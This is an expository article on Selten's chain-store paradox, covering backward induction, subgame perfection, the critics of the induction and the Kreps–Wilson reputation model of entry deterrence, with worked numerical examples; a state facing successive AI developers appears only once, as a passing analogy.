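# The chain-store paradox: reputation, entry deterrence and states facing successive AI developers

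## The chain-store game and the ideas needed to analyse it

The chain-store paradox is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. An established firm, the incumbent, faces a series of possible competitors, the entrants, one at a time. If one enters the market, the incumbent can fight, for instance with a price war that costs both sides money, or acquiesce and share the market. Fighting any single entrant costs more than acquiescing. But later entrants see how the incumbent responds, so the problem is whether fighting one entrant at a loss can be profitable overall by deterring others.

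Intuitively, a seller with branches in many markets can deter rivals by slashing its prices in one of them. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, quote the economist F. M. Scherer on the "demonstration effect" of such a price cut, which scares rivals away from the seller's other markets, where it earns back its loss. Whether this reasoning holds matters to lawyers because a ban on predatory pricing (cutting prices to drive rivals out or keep them out) would serve little purpose if no sensible firm would ever try it. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, traces the idea of predatory pricing back to Adam Smith and reports that economists and lawyers still disagreed on whether the threat could work.

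The German economist Reinhard Selten, in *The chain store paradox* (1974), reduced the question to a game small enough to solve exactly. If the players reason strictly from the last town back to the first, the incumbent gives way every time. Selten called this a paradox because he thought well-informed people would act very differently. He warned in the abstract that the shops are only a convenient way to describe the game, not a model of a real situation. Any long-lived player who meets one challenger after another may face the same choice. A government dealing with successive hostage-takers or successive AI developers might be an example.

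### The rules and the payoffs

A chain store has one branch in each of 20 towns. Each town also has one local businesswoman with enough capital to open a rival shop. These potential entrants each decide once whether to enter, in order from entrant 1 to entrant 20. If an entrant opens a shop, the chain either fights or acquiesces (Selten called these responses "aggressive" and "cooperative"); otherwise it has nothing to decide in that town. Everyone learns what happened in each town before the next entrant decides.

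The chain wants the largest possible total payoff over all 20 towns. Each entrant cares only about her own payoff, and the players cannot make binding deals. Giving each entrant just one date to act is artificial, but Rosenthal (1981) judged in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* that it does not seriously distort the question of deterrence.

The stage game is a single encounter between the chain and one entrant. It can end in three ways, and each side's payoff is a number measuring how much that side values the ending.

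| What happens in the town | Entrant receives | Incumbent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent acquiesces | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

In a game theory textbook, Bonanno (2015) reads these numbers as millions of dollars. The chain makes 5 as a monopolist, and the businesswoman makes 1 by investing elsewhere. If they share the town, they make 2 each. If they fight a price war, neither makes a profit.

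Bonanno also gives a two-town version of the incumbent's case for fighting. Suppose the chain fights in the first town, and the second businesswoman sees this and stays out. The chain collects 0 + 5 = 5. If it acquiesces in the first town and so invites entry in the second, it collects 2 + 2 = 4. Fighting looks better by 1, but only if it would actually deter the second businesswoman. Testing that condition requires some definitions.

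### One town on its own

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice for every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that the plan itself makes unlikely. With one town, the entrant's strategies are "enter" and "stay out", and the incumbent's are "fight if she enters" and "acquiesce if she enters". With 20 towns, the incumbent's strategies are far more complicated, because its reply in each town may depend on everything that happened in the earlier ones. Each earlier town can have ended in any of three ways, so a full plan for the incumbent has to cover about 1.7 billion situations.

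A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The single encounter has two Nash equilibria in which no player randomises.

In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent acquiesces. The entrant gets 2 and would get 1 by staying out, while the incumbent gets 2 and would get 0 by fighting. Neither therefore has a reason to change strategy.

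In the other, the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant stays out. She gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering. The incumbent gets 5, and would still get 5 if it dropped the plan to fight, because nobody enters. So "always fight, never enter" also passes the test. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, notes that it also passes when the game runs through all 20 markets.

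This second equilibrium depends on a threat that is not credible (Bonanno's term is an "incredible threat"). A credible threat is one that the player making it would find worthwhile to carry out once somebody had defied it. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 0 by carrying out its threat and 2 by backing down, so it would back down. An entrant who knows these payoffs should therefore ignore the threat. The threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium because the definition requires only that no player could do better given what the others are actually going to do, and in this equilibrium the entrant stays out, so the incumbent never has to carry out the threat.

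Backward induction does test it. The analyst finds the best choice for whoever makes the last move of the game, treats that choice as settled, and then does the same for the move before, continuing back to the beginning. In the single encounter, the incumbent moves last and acquiesces, because it prefers 2 to 0. The entrant therefore gets 2 by entering and 1 by staying out, so it enters. Only the first equilibrium survives. The method also makes the long game tractable, because the analyst can settle one move at a time instead of comparing billions of plans.

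Selten had already turned this requirement into a general definition, subgame perfection, which he introduced in 1965, according to Econlib, nearly a decade before the chain-store paper. A subgame is a part of a game that can stand as a game by itself. It starts at one player's move, when that player knows exactly what has happened so far, and includes everything that can follow. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The incumbent's move after entry is a subgame with only one decision. "Fight" is not the best choice there, so "always fight, never enter" is not subgame perfect.

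Powell, in *Some introductory notes on game theory*, finds the same flaw in the doctrine of massive retaliation, the American threat to answer a Soviet challenge with an all-out nuclear attack. If the Soviet Union leaves the status quo alone, both sides get 0. If it challenges and the United States submits, the Soviet Union gains 8 and the United States loses 8. If the United States attacks, the Soviet Union retaliates and both lose 10. It is a Nash equilibrium for the United States to threaten an attack and the Soviet Union to leave the status quo alone. But if the Soviet Union did challenge, the United States would submit, because it would lose 8 rather than 10. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore has the Soviet Union challenging and the United States submitting.

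### Putting the payoffs on a common scale

Only the ranking of the outcomes matters in a single encounter, but over many encounters the sizes of the payoffs matter too, because the incumbent has to weigh the cost of a fight against the profit from the entrants it scares away. Kreps and Wilson use a scale that makes this comparison easy. Adding the same amount to all of one player's payoffs, or dividing them all by the same positive number, changes none of that player's decisions. We can therefore fix two points on each player's scale and describe the rest with a single number.

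The incumbent's payoffs can be rescaled to *a* when an entrant stays out, 0 when the incumbent acquiesces and −1 when it fights. In Selten's game, subtracting 2 from each of the incumbent's payoffs and dividing by 2 turns 5, 2 and 0 into 1.5, 0 and −1. The entrant's payoffs can be rescaled so that she gets 0 from staying out and 1 more from a peaceful entry than from a fought one. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 turns her payoffs of 1, 2 and 0 into 0, 0.5 and −0.5.

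| Outcome | Entrant | In Selten's game | Incumbent | In Selten's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 0 | *a* | 1.5 |
| Incumbent acquiesces | *b* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Incumbent fights | *b* − 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The number *a* is the incumbent's gain from deterring one entry divided by its loss from one fight. When *a* is 1.5, deterring one entrant more than makes up for one fight. On this scale, Bonanno's two-town sum still favours fighting first, which yields −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, over acquiescing twice, which yields 0.

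The number *b* takes a little more work. Let *G* be what the entrant gains, compared with staying out, if nobody opposes her, and let *L* be what she loses if the incumbent fights. Suppose she puts the probability of a fight at *q*. Entering is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* to her on average, and this is positive only when

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right, *b*, is the highest risk of a fight that the entrant will accept. Kreps and Wilson express the same condition as a chance of at least 1 − *b* that the incumbent will acquiesce. Selten's entrants stand to gain 1 and to lose 1, so *b* is 0.5 and they enter whenever they think a fight is less likely than not. An entrant with 9 to gain and 1 to lose has a *b* of 0.9, so she stays out only if a fight is nearly certain. If she has 1 to gain and 9 to lose, *b* is 0.1 and any risk above one in ten keeps her out.

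Some entrants gain from entering even when the incumbent fights. For them *L* is negative and *b* is greater than 1. Such an entrant is undeterrable, because no probability exceeds 1 and so no threat can keep her out, however firmly she believes it.

A fight costs money today, while the entrants it deters would have come later, and most people value later money less. The discount factor, written ρ, is the present value of one unit of payoff received at the next encounter. Selten's chain store adds up its 20 results without discounting, so ρ = 1. Rasmusen relates ρ to the more familiar discount rate: a rate of 100 per cent per period is a discount factor of 0.5. With *a* = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, deterring the next entrant is worth 0.75 today, which is less than the fight's cost of 1. Deterring the next two is worth 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125, which just covers it. If ρ is below 0.4, even deterring an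 endless line of entrants is worth less than one fight costs. Kreps and Wilson give the general threshold as 1/(*a* + 1). In their model, an incumbent with a discount factor below this threshold acquiesces at the first entry unless it likes to fight.

### What the players know about one another

So far the entrants have known the incumbent's payoffs exactly. Selten's game also assumes, as Rosenthal spells out, that each player knows the rules and everyone's payoffs, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that he knows them, and so on without end. A fact known in this way is called common knowledge.

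The upper levels matter here, as an example that Kreps and Wilson credit to the economist Paul Milgrom shows. Every entrant knows that the incumbent loses by fighting, but none is sure that the other entrants know it. Entrant 1 may then stay out because she expects the incumbent to fight her to impress entrant 2. Entrant 2 may reason in the same way about entrant 3, so the threat can still work. Selten's argument needs the incumbent's payoffs to be common knowledge, which Kreps and Wilson regard as a very strong assumption about real life.

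The usual way to relax it is to let players have types, which are private characteristics, above all payoffs, to which the other players can only assign probabilities. Selten's incumbent is weak, meaning that it loses by fighting a single entrant. A strong incumbent prefers to fight even in a single encounter. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a strong incumbent facing entry gets 0 for fighting and −1 for acquiescing, the reverse of the weak incumbent's payoffs. They suggest that entrants may be unsure of the incumbent's costs, or may suspect that it simply enjoys being tough. The incumbent knows its own type, but the entrants have to infer it from the incumbent's actions.

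Bayes' rule says how a reasonable observer should do this. After a fight, the probability that the incumbent is strong becomes

P(strong and fights) / [P(strong and fights) + P(weak and fights)].

Suppose entrants initially believe that 10 per cent of incumbents are strong and always fight, while the rest are weak and bluff by fighting one time in three. Out of 300 incumbents, all 30 strong ones fight, and so do 90 of the 270 weak ones. After an entrant sees an incumbent fight once, the probability that the incumbent is strong rises from 10 to 25 per cent (30 out of 120). If weak incumbents keep bluffing at the same rate, a second fight raises it to 50 per cent and a third to 75. A single acquiescence reduces it to zero, because strong incumbents always fight.

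This probability is the incumbent's reputation. Its effect is easiest to see in the last town, where a weak incumbent will acquiesce because there are no later entrants to deter. The risk of a fight there is therefore the probability that the incumbent is strong. The entrant compares this probability with *b*, so if *b* = 0.5, she enters when it is 25 per cent and stays out when it is 75 per cent.

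Entrants learn less from a fight the more often weak incumbents bluff. A single fight would prove the incumbent strong if weak incumbents never bluffed, but entrants would keep their 10 per cent estimate if weak incumbents always did. The one-in-three rate above is an assumption. In a full solution, the rate must be one that a weak incumbent would choose given what entrants believe. Sequential equilibrium, a refinement of subgame perfection, imposes this requirement.

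The chain cannot build a reputation in the game as Selten wrote it. The entrants assign zero probability to the chain being strong, and that probability stays at zero however many price wars they see. Trockel observes that the chain cannot make any entrant believe it is a predator, because they all know it is not.

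## Selten's paradox: why a rational incumbent should never fight

Backward induction solves the 20-town game in the same way as the single encounter, only with more steps. The argument needs three premises.

1. Everyone knows that town 20 is the last.
2. The payoffs are common knowledge.
3. Whoever has to move picks what pays best from that point on, and all the players go on expecting this of one another whatever has happened so far.

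The argument starts in town 20, where the chain has no later entrants to deter. Entrant 20 therefore enters and the chain acquiesces, just as in the single encounter. She enters regardless of what happened in towns 1 to 19, even if the chain fought a price war in every one of them.

A fight in town 19 would be worthwhile only if it kept entrant 20 out, which would raise the chain's payoff in the last town from 2 to 5, a gain of 3 against the 2 lost by fighting. Entrant 20 will enter regardless, so the chain acquiesces in town 19, and entrant 19, who foresees this, enters. Nothing the chain does in town 18 can change the result in town 19 or town 20, so a fight in town 18 would be wasted too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. All 20 entrants enter, the chain acquiesces every time, and it earns 20 × 2 = 40.

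Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, call this induction "inexorable". Adding towns does not weaken it, so a chain with a thousand branches would acquiesce to entry in every town.

### The deterrence theory

Selten compared this with a plan he called the deterrence theory, in which the chain follows the induction only in the last few towns. Suppose it fights anyone who enters in towns 1 to 17 and acquiesces in towns 18, 19 and 20. If the first 17 entrants expect this, they stay out, and the chain earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91, more than twice what it gets by following the induction throughout.

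Some of the early entrants might test the chain. Each time it fights, it loses the 5 it would have made as a monopolist, so *k* fights leave it with 91 − 5*k*. Ten fights leave 41, which is still above 40, but an eleventh brings the total down to 36. The chain therefore comes out ahead even if ten of the first 17 entrants don't believe it will fight, as long as the other seven stay out. Trockel does a similar sum for a chain that fights the first seven entrants and thereby scares off the next nine, earning 45 from those nine towns alone.

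The cut-off of three is only Selten's example, and he left the chain to judge how many towns to give up at the end. If the chain gives up the last *m* towns and deters everyone before them, it earns 100 − 3*m*, so it wants *m* to be as small as possible.

Backward induction undermines any cut-off, though. Suppose everyone knows that the chain will acquiesce in the last three towns. Entrants 18, 19 and 20 will then enter whatever happens in town 17, so a fight there deters nobody and the chain has no reason to start one. Entrant 17 can see this and enters. The same reasoning then applies to town 16 and each earlier town, back to town 1. The deterrence theory works only if people apply this reasoning to the last three towns but not to town 17.

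### Why Selten called it a paradox

Selten accepted the proof, but in a passage quoted in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023), he wrote that he would follow the deterrence theory if he had to play as the chain store. He thought most people shared this inclination. In his experience, mathematically trained people saw that the induction was valid, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

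The paradox is therefore a strange but true result, not a contradiction within the theory. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, discussing a similar small game in *Opinion 70*, uses the philosopher Quine's term for such a result, "veridical paradox". The difficulty for Selten was that people who agreed the result was true, including Selten himself, would not act on it.

Selten first considered whether such people might have other motives. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a known number of times, backward induction again implies that they should betray each other from the first round. Selten thought feelings that arise during play could explain cooperation in this game. For example, a player may come to dislike letting a partner down. He found this kind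 of explanation less satisfactory for the chain store.

He turned instead to the limits of human rationality and proposed that people make decisions on three levels. On the routine level, they do what worked before in situations that seem roughly similar. On the level of imagination, they picture how each option might turn out, much as a computer runs a simulation. On the level of reasoning, they deliberately analyse the problem with a simplified model, but they have to imagine the model's assumptions first. People decide by routine which levels to use and which answer to follow if the levels give different ones.

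A chain-store manager who reasons through the game will conclude by backward induction that the store should never fight. But the same manager may also imagine the second businesswoman hearing about the price war in the first town and investing her money elsewhere. Experience may have taught the manager to trust this imagined outcome over the induction. That could even be wise, since a valid argument from a poor model can lead to a bad decision.

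Selten's theory explains how someone can understand a proof and still not act on it, but it is much less useful for predicting what an incumbent will do. Because routine determines the final choice, almost any choice is compatible with the theory unless the observer knows a great deal about the decision-maker's experience. The theory also leaves open whether the manager who fights is making a mistake, which depends on the three premises.

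### When the payoffs are not common knowledge

The second premise is the easiest to violate, as Milgrom's example of entrants unsure what the others know has already shown. Milgrom and Roberts give a numerical version.

The game has two entrants and three equally likely situations, *a*, *b* and *c*. In *a*, the incumbent is a predator that always fights. In *b* and *c*, it is an ordinary firm that gets 1 if an entrant stays out, 0 if it acquiesces and −0.2 if it fights. An entrant gets 1 from a peaceful entry, 0 from a fight and 0.8 from staying out. The incumbent knows whether it is a predator but cannot tell *b* from *c*. The first entrant knows which situation they are in. The second entrant recognises *c* but cannot tell *a* from *b*.

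Suppose the situation is *c*, so that all three players know the incumbent is an ordinary firm. If it acquiesces to the first entrant, it reveals that it is ordinary, the second also enters, and it earns 0 in total. If it fights, it loses 0.2. But as far as the incumbent knows, there is an even chance that the situation is *b*, in which case the second entrant would think the incumbent equally likely to be a predator or an ordinary firm, expect only 0.5 from entering, and stay out. Fighting is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 on average, so the incumbent would fight. The first entrant knows that the incumbent is not a predator, but she also knows that it would fight, so she stays out.

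Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, later developed full solutions by assuming that entrants have a small doubt about the incumbent. Rosenthal thought the paradox needed an answer even without that doubt. He conceded that probably no real game has complete information, but said some come close enough for the assumption to be reasonable.

### Rosenthal's proposal

Rosenthal rejected the third premise, that players can count on one another to choose what pays best. In his first example, Player 1 can either take a sure sum of money or let Player 2 decide. Player 2 then chooses between giving both players nothing and giving Player 1 a million dollars and herself one dollar. By backward induction, Player 2 will take the dollar, so Player 1 should refuse any sure sum below a million.

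Rosenthal put this choice to various people and told them that Player 2 was a very sensible person who would remain anonymous. They were always willing to settle for less than a million. Dislike of risk cannot fully explain this, because there is no risk unless Player 2 might turn down the dollar. Rosenthal concluded that when the stakes are high enough, people usually do not rely completely on others being rational.

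He proposed that players treat one another's moves as they would treat chance. Each player assigns a probability to every later choice in the game and works backwards using those probabilities. The probabilities can reflect the chance that other players will make mistakes, decide that a full analysis is not worth the effort, or have a different idea of what is rational.

A small doubt of this kind can have large effects in a long game. Rosenthal showed this with a game now called the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or let it continue. The stakes grow as the game goes on, but a player who continues loses a little if the other stops on the next move. Under backward induction, the first player stops at once.

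Rosenthal then supposed that a player picks the better of two options with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in payoff between them. At the last move, stopping is better by 1, so the player stops with probability 0.9. The player who moves just before gets 8 by stopping and expects 7.3 by continuing, given the 10 per cent chance that the last player also continues. The difference is now 0.7, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.78. One move earlier it falls to about 0.64. Further back, continuing becomes the better option, and its probability reaches 1 well before the calculation gets back to the first move.

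Kaneko and Ishikawa obtain a similar reversal without random choices. Their players may be unable to compare close payoffs, and when they cannot tell which option is better, they carry on as before. Players with fine enough judgement stop at once, but if at least one player's judgement is coarse, the game tends to run almost to its end.

Rosenthal thought that doubts would compound in the chain-store game too, and that the chain would deter a large share of entrants. He left out the details, and his argument has a gap. The chain faces the same payoffs in town 20 whether it fights or acquiesces in town 19. If the probability of each move depends only on differences in payoff, as in the centipede example, entrant 20 is equally likely to enter in both cases. A fight in town 19 therefore still lowers the chain's payoff by 2 and brings no later gain. The same is true in town 18 and every earlier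 town, so the doubts don't compound.

Deterrence also requires that entrants who see a fight become more inclined to expect another. The effect on each entrant can be small and still make fighting worthwhile. The chain gains 3 by keeping out an entrant to whom it would otherwise acquiesce, and a fight costs it 2. In town 19, with one entrant still to come, a fight has to lower that entrant's chance of entering by more than about 67 percentage points to be worthwhile. In town 10, with ten still to come, lowering each one's chance by 7 percentage points is enough. Milgrom and Roberts credit a 1979 draft by Macgregor with verifying that Rosenthal's approach can resolve the paradox. They add an example in which the chain believes that entrants simply expect it to keep doing what it has done before.

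### What an entrant should conclude from a fight

Philosophers and game theorists have argued at length over whether a fight should change an entrant's expectations. According to Kamiński (2017), the chain-store and centipede games led to criticism of backward induction from the late 1970s. The difficulty is that the chain cannot choose sensibly in town 1 without knowing how entrant 2 would react to a fight. But if the three premises are true, there will be no fight, so the chain has to ask what entrant 2 would believe after seeing something that her theory rules out.

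On Selten's premises, an entrant would not change her beliefs about the incumbent, however many fights she had seen. Rosenthal found this hard to accept. He described a game in which Player 2 gets to move only if Player 1 has already made a choice that belongs to no Nash equilibrium. Player 2 must then decide whether to rely on Player 1 to choose sensibly next time. Rosenthal thought it hopeless to look for an answer without information from outside the model.

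One way to defend the premise is to treat a fight as a slip. Selten did this in a 1975 refinement of subgame perfection, in which each player has a tiny, independent chance of making the wrong move by accident at every turn. An accident in town 1 is no evidence about town 2, so entrant 2 should enter as planned. This is reasonable after one fight, but Trockel asks what entrant 8 should do after seeing seven. If the chance of a slip is one in a hundred, the probability of seven in a row is one in 100 trillion. Almost any other explanation the entrant had not completely ruled out would be more likely.

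Several critics went further in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Ken Binmore argued that backward induction depends on what rational players would do after one of them had acted irrationally, and that nobody can say this without a theory of why people make mistakes. Philip Reny showed that in many games the players cannot keep a common belief in one another's rationality at every point, because they can reach some points only through an irrational move. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden similarly argued that a player who cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma may destroy the other's belief that she is rational. Neither player can therefore assume that this belief will survive whatever they do, but backward induction requires it to. Similarly, a chain considering fighting in town 1 cannot assume that entrant 2 would still expect it to acquiesce.

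Robert Aumann defended the induction with a theorem in 1995. He proved that players in games like Selten's will follow backward induction if it is common knowledge that each player would choose rationally at every one of their moves, including moves the game never reaches. Aumann regarded this condition as an ideal that real players rarely meet. Kaneko and Ishikawa credit him with showing that the reasoning is valid, but not with resolving the conflict between it and what people do.

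The theorem and the objections are compatible. Aumann's players have their knowledge before the game begins, and his model does not describe how they would revise it after a surprise, which a chain considering a fight would need to know. The objections cast doubt on whether Selten's argument proves fighting irrational, but they do not show that fighting is profitable. An entrant who no longer knows what to think of the chain might decide that it had made a mistake or was bluffing, and enter anyway. To show that fighting is rational, critics would have to explain what entrants will believe after they see a fight.

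Trockel tried to do this while keeping the payoffs known and all the players rational. He changed the order of moves so that the chain chooses its response in each town before it knows whether the entrant will come, and the entrant decides without knowing what the chain has chosen. He considered this the same decision, because the chain's choice matters only if she enters. In the new version, "always fight, never enter" is a sequential equilibrium, so an entrant can doubt that the chain will acquiesce without doubting that it is rational. But the change removes an important feature of Selten's game, in which the chain decides after the new shop has opened and knows that fighting will cost it 2. A chain that chooses in advance and expects nobody to enter loses nothing by planning to fight.

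### When there is no last entrant

Without the first premise, there is no last entrant from which to start the induction. Milgrom and Roberts analyse a game with an endless line of entrants who all know the chain's payoffs. Suppose that entrants stay out as long as the chain has never acquiesced, but all enter once it has. The chain fights any entrant if it has never acquiesced, and otherwise acquiesces.

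With Selten's payoffs, fighting is at least as good as acquiescing if ρ is at least 0.4, the threshold already given for an endless line of entrants. With ρ = 0.9, fighting now and earning 5 in every later town is worth 45 today, while acquiescing from now on is worth 20. The threat is credible because the chain would lose its monopoly in all the later towns if it backed down once. After that, it would have no reason to fight, since entrants would keep coming anyway.

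The line of entrants does not have to be endless, because the factor ρ can also stand for the probability that another entrant will follow the present one. If this probability is always 90 per cent, there will be ten entrants on average, and a chain that does not discount the future can deter them. Yet if there are exactly 20 entrants and everyone knows the number, the chain cannot deter any of them. The induction works even if the players do not know exactly when the game will end, as long as they all know some upper limit from which to reason backwards. Rosenthal doubted that a real firm would behave very differently in the early stages of a long game just because the game had an end.

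In the endless game, it is also an equilibrium for every entrant to enter and for the chain never to fight, however patient it is. Many other equilibria lie in between. With ρ = 0.9, for instance, the chain could defend every second town and acquiesce in the rest. A fight in a defended town would cost it 2 and preserve a gain of 3 in every second town after that, which is worth about 12.8 today. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the chain is patient enough there are uncountably many such equilibria, and they conclude that the model has no real predictive power. The payoffs do not determine which towns the chain will defend, because that depends on what the entrants happen to expect. The entrants also learn nothing about the chain's motives by watching it.

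These equilibria also cannot explain actual price wars. If nobody randomises, each entrant knows whether the chain will defend her town and enters only if it will not, so the chain never has to fight. Milgrom and Roberts therefore returned to a finite sequence of entrants and dropped the assumption that the entrants are certain about the incumbent.

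## The Kreps–Wilson model: a small doubt makes fighting rational

Kreps and Wilson also dropped the assumption of complete information, in a simpler model published in the same journal issue as Milgrom and Roberts's. They kept the rest of Selten's game, including the known number of towns, but had the entrants assign a small probability, δ, to the incumbent being strong. They credit Rosenthal with first attributing the paradox to complete information, though he despaired of solving a realistic version of the game.

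A weak incumbent still loses money on every fight, just like Selten's chain. But if there are enough entrants, it is now willing to fight all but the last few, and the earlier ones stay out because they expect this.

### What counts as a solution

The incumbent's reputation, *p*, is the probability that the next entrant assigns to the incumbent being strong, and it starts at δ. From here on, the entrants are numbered backwards, because the solution again works from the end of the game. Entrant 20 is the businesswoman in the first town and entrant 1 is the one in the last, so when entrant *n* decides, there are *n* towns left, counting her own.

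Subgame perfection is too weak a test for this game because it rules out empty threats only in the last town. A subgame has to start where the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far, and an entrant never does, because she doesn't know which kind of incumbent she faces. The only subgames within the larger game therefore start at the incumbent's reply in the last town.

In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed a stricter test, which requires a solution to specify the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Whenever a player has to move, she must assign probabilities to what might have happened so far. These probabilities must fit the strategies and follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Her choice must also be the best one for the rest of the game, given her beliefs and the other players' strategies. These conditions must hold at every point in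 the game, including points that nobody expects to reach. Strategies and beliefs that meet them form a sequential equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one, and every sequential equilibrium is also subgame perfect.

Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after a player makes a move that the strategies gave zero probability. The analyst has to supply a belief in that case, and part of the later argument about this model concerns which beliefs are reasonable.

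### Working back from the last town

On the common scale, a weak incumbent gets *a* if an entrant stays out. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent gets 0 by acquiescing and −1 by fighting. The highest probability of a fight that an entrant will accept is *b*. Kreps and Wilson take *a* to be greater than 1 and *b* to lie between 0 and 1.

A weak incumbent acquiesces in the last town, so entrant 1 stays out if *p* is above *b* and enters if it is below. Selten's induction already fails here, because it required the last entrant to enter regardless of earlier play, and her choice now depends on what she has seen.

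Now consider entrant 2, and suppose that *p* is below *b*, so entrant 1 will enter unless *p* rises. If weak incumbents never fought entrant 2, a fight would prove the incumbent strong and entrant 1 would stay out. A weak incumbent would then lose 1 by fighting but gain *a*, so it would want to fight. If weak incumbents always fought entrant 2, a fight would not change *p* and entrant 1 would still enter. A weak incumbent would then lose 1 by fighting and gain nothing, so it would want to acquiesce. Weak incumbents therefore can't follow either rule in equilibrium.

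The weak incumbent must therefore sometimes fight and sometimes acquiesce, which it will do only if the two are worth the same to it. That requires entrant 1 to sometimes stay out after a fight and sometimes enter. She will do both only if they are worth the same to her, so the fight must raise the incumbent's reputation to exactly *b*.

Strong incumbents always fight, so the reputation after a fight equals *p* divided by the total chance of a fight from either kind of incumbent. For this reputation to equal *b*, the total chance must be *p*/*b*. Entrant 2 enters if that chance is less than *b*. Since *p*/*b* is less than *b* when *p* is less than *b*², she enters if *p* is less than *b*².

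The same reasoning applies to entrant 3. A fight has to lift the reputation to *b*², the level at which entrant 2 is undecided. The total chance of a fight is then *p*/*b*², so entrant 3 enters if *p* is less than *b*³. The threshold is multiplied by *b* again for each earlier town.

The whole equilibrium is as follows.

- Entrant *n* stays out if *p* > *b*ⁿ and enters if *p* < *b*ⁿ. If *p* = *b*ⁿ, she stays out with probability 1/*a*.
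- A strong incumbent always fights.
- A weak incumbent acquiesces to entrant 1. It fights any earlier entrant *n* for certain if *p* ≥ *b*ⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise with probability (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹].
- If entrant *n* stays out, *p* does not change. If she enters and the incumbent fights, *p* rises to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, or stays where it was if it was already higher. If the incumbent acquiesces, *p* falls to 0 and remains there.

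The probability 1/*a* makes the weak incumbent indifferent between fighting and acquiescing. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1, and a 1/*a* chance that the next entrant stays out raises its expected payoff by (1/*a*) × *a* = 1. With Selten's monetary payoffs, fighting costs 2 and brings a two-thirds chance of gaining 3.

A weak incumbent has no reason of its own to fight at exactly the stated rate, since it does equally well whether or not it fights. The rate is fixed because at any other rate the entrants' beliefs would shift, and one of the two choices would become clearly better. A strong incumbent prefers to fight because fighting earns it more in the current market and keeps more entrants out of later ones.

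### Selten's 20 towns again

In Selten's game *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.5. Suppose the entrants initially believe that one incumbent in ten is strong, so δ = 0.1. Counting back from the last entrant, the thresholds are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and they keep halving. A reputation of 0.1 is above the threshold for entrant 4 and for everyone who moves before her, so the first 17 entrants stay out. It is below the threshold for entrant 3, who enters.

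| Entrant | Reputation when she decides | Threshold *b*ⁿ | Chance that a weak incumbent would fight her | Total chance of a fight | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 5 | 0.1 | 0.031 or less | 1 | 1 | Stays out |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 7/9 | 0.8 | Stays out |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1/3 | 0.4 | Enters |
| 2, after one fight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.5 | Stays out with probability 2/3 |
| 1, after two fights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Stays out with probability 2/3 |

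When entrant 3 comes in, a weak incumbent fights her with probability 1/3. The earlier illustration of Bayes' rule assumed the same rate of bluffing, so a fight again raises the reputation from 0.1 to 0.25. Entrant 2 is then indifferent between entering and staying out. If she stays out, the reputation is still 0.25 when entrant 1 decides, which is too low to deter entrant 1. If the incumbent acquiesces to entrant 3 instead, everybody knows it is weak and both remaining entrants come in.

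A weak incumbent earns 17 × 5 = 85 from the first 17 towns. If it acquiesces to entrant 3, it makes 2 in each of the last three towns, or 6. If it fights her, it makes nothing in that town. With probability 2/3, entrant 2 then stays out and the incumbent collects 5 + 2 = 7 from the last two towns. With probability 1/3 she enters, and it can expect 4 from those towns whether it fights or acquiesces. Fighting entrant 3 therefore also earns it 6 on average, so its expected total is 91 either way.

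This is the figure Selten got from his deterrence theory, in which the chain defends the first 17 towns and gives up the last three. Selten picked three as an example and had no way to stop the cut-off from unravelling. Here the cut-off follows from δ and *b*, and it does not unravel. A weak incumbent may still fight entrant 3, because a fight might keep entrant 2 away. Entrant 4 therefore cannot take the outcome in the later towns as given. She faces a four-in-five chance of a fight and stays out.

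The model also avoids a problem raised by critics of backward induction, who asked what an entrant should think when she sees a fight that her own theory rules out. Here, the entrants believe from the start that the incumbent might be strong and so might fight. As long as it has never acquiesced, they can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after a fight.

### How small the doubt can be

Reducing the doubt from one in ten to one in a thousand changes the outcome less than one might expect. The threshold for entrant 10 is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, which is just below 0.001. She stays out, but only narrowly, because she puts the chance of a fight at 51 per cent. Entrant 11 and everyone before her are certain they would face a fight.

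An argument Kreps and Wilson give for their uniqueness result shows why so little doubt is needed. An entrant comes in only if she thinks the chance of a fight is at most *b*. If the incumbent then fights, its reputation is divided by that chance, so with *b* = 0.5 it at least doubles. Starting from 0.001, nine fights would carry it past 0.5, where the risk of meeting a strong incumbent is enough by itself to keep everyone out. So while the incumbent keeps fighting, at most nine entrants can come in, whether the line has 20 towns or 20,000. At the start of a long line, a weak incumbent would gain far more from thousands of quiet towns than it would lose in nine fights. The entrants can work this out too, so the early ones stay out.

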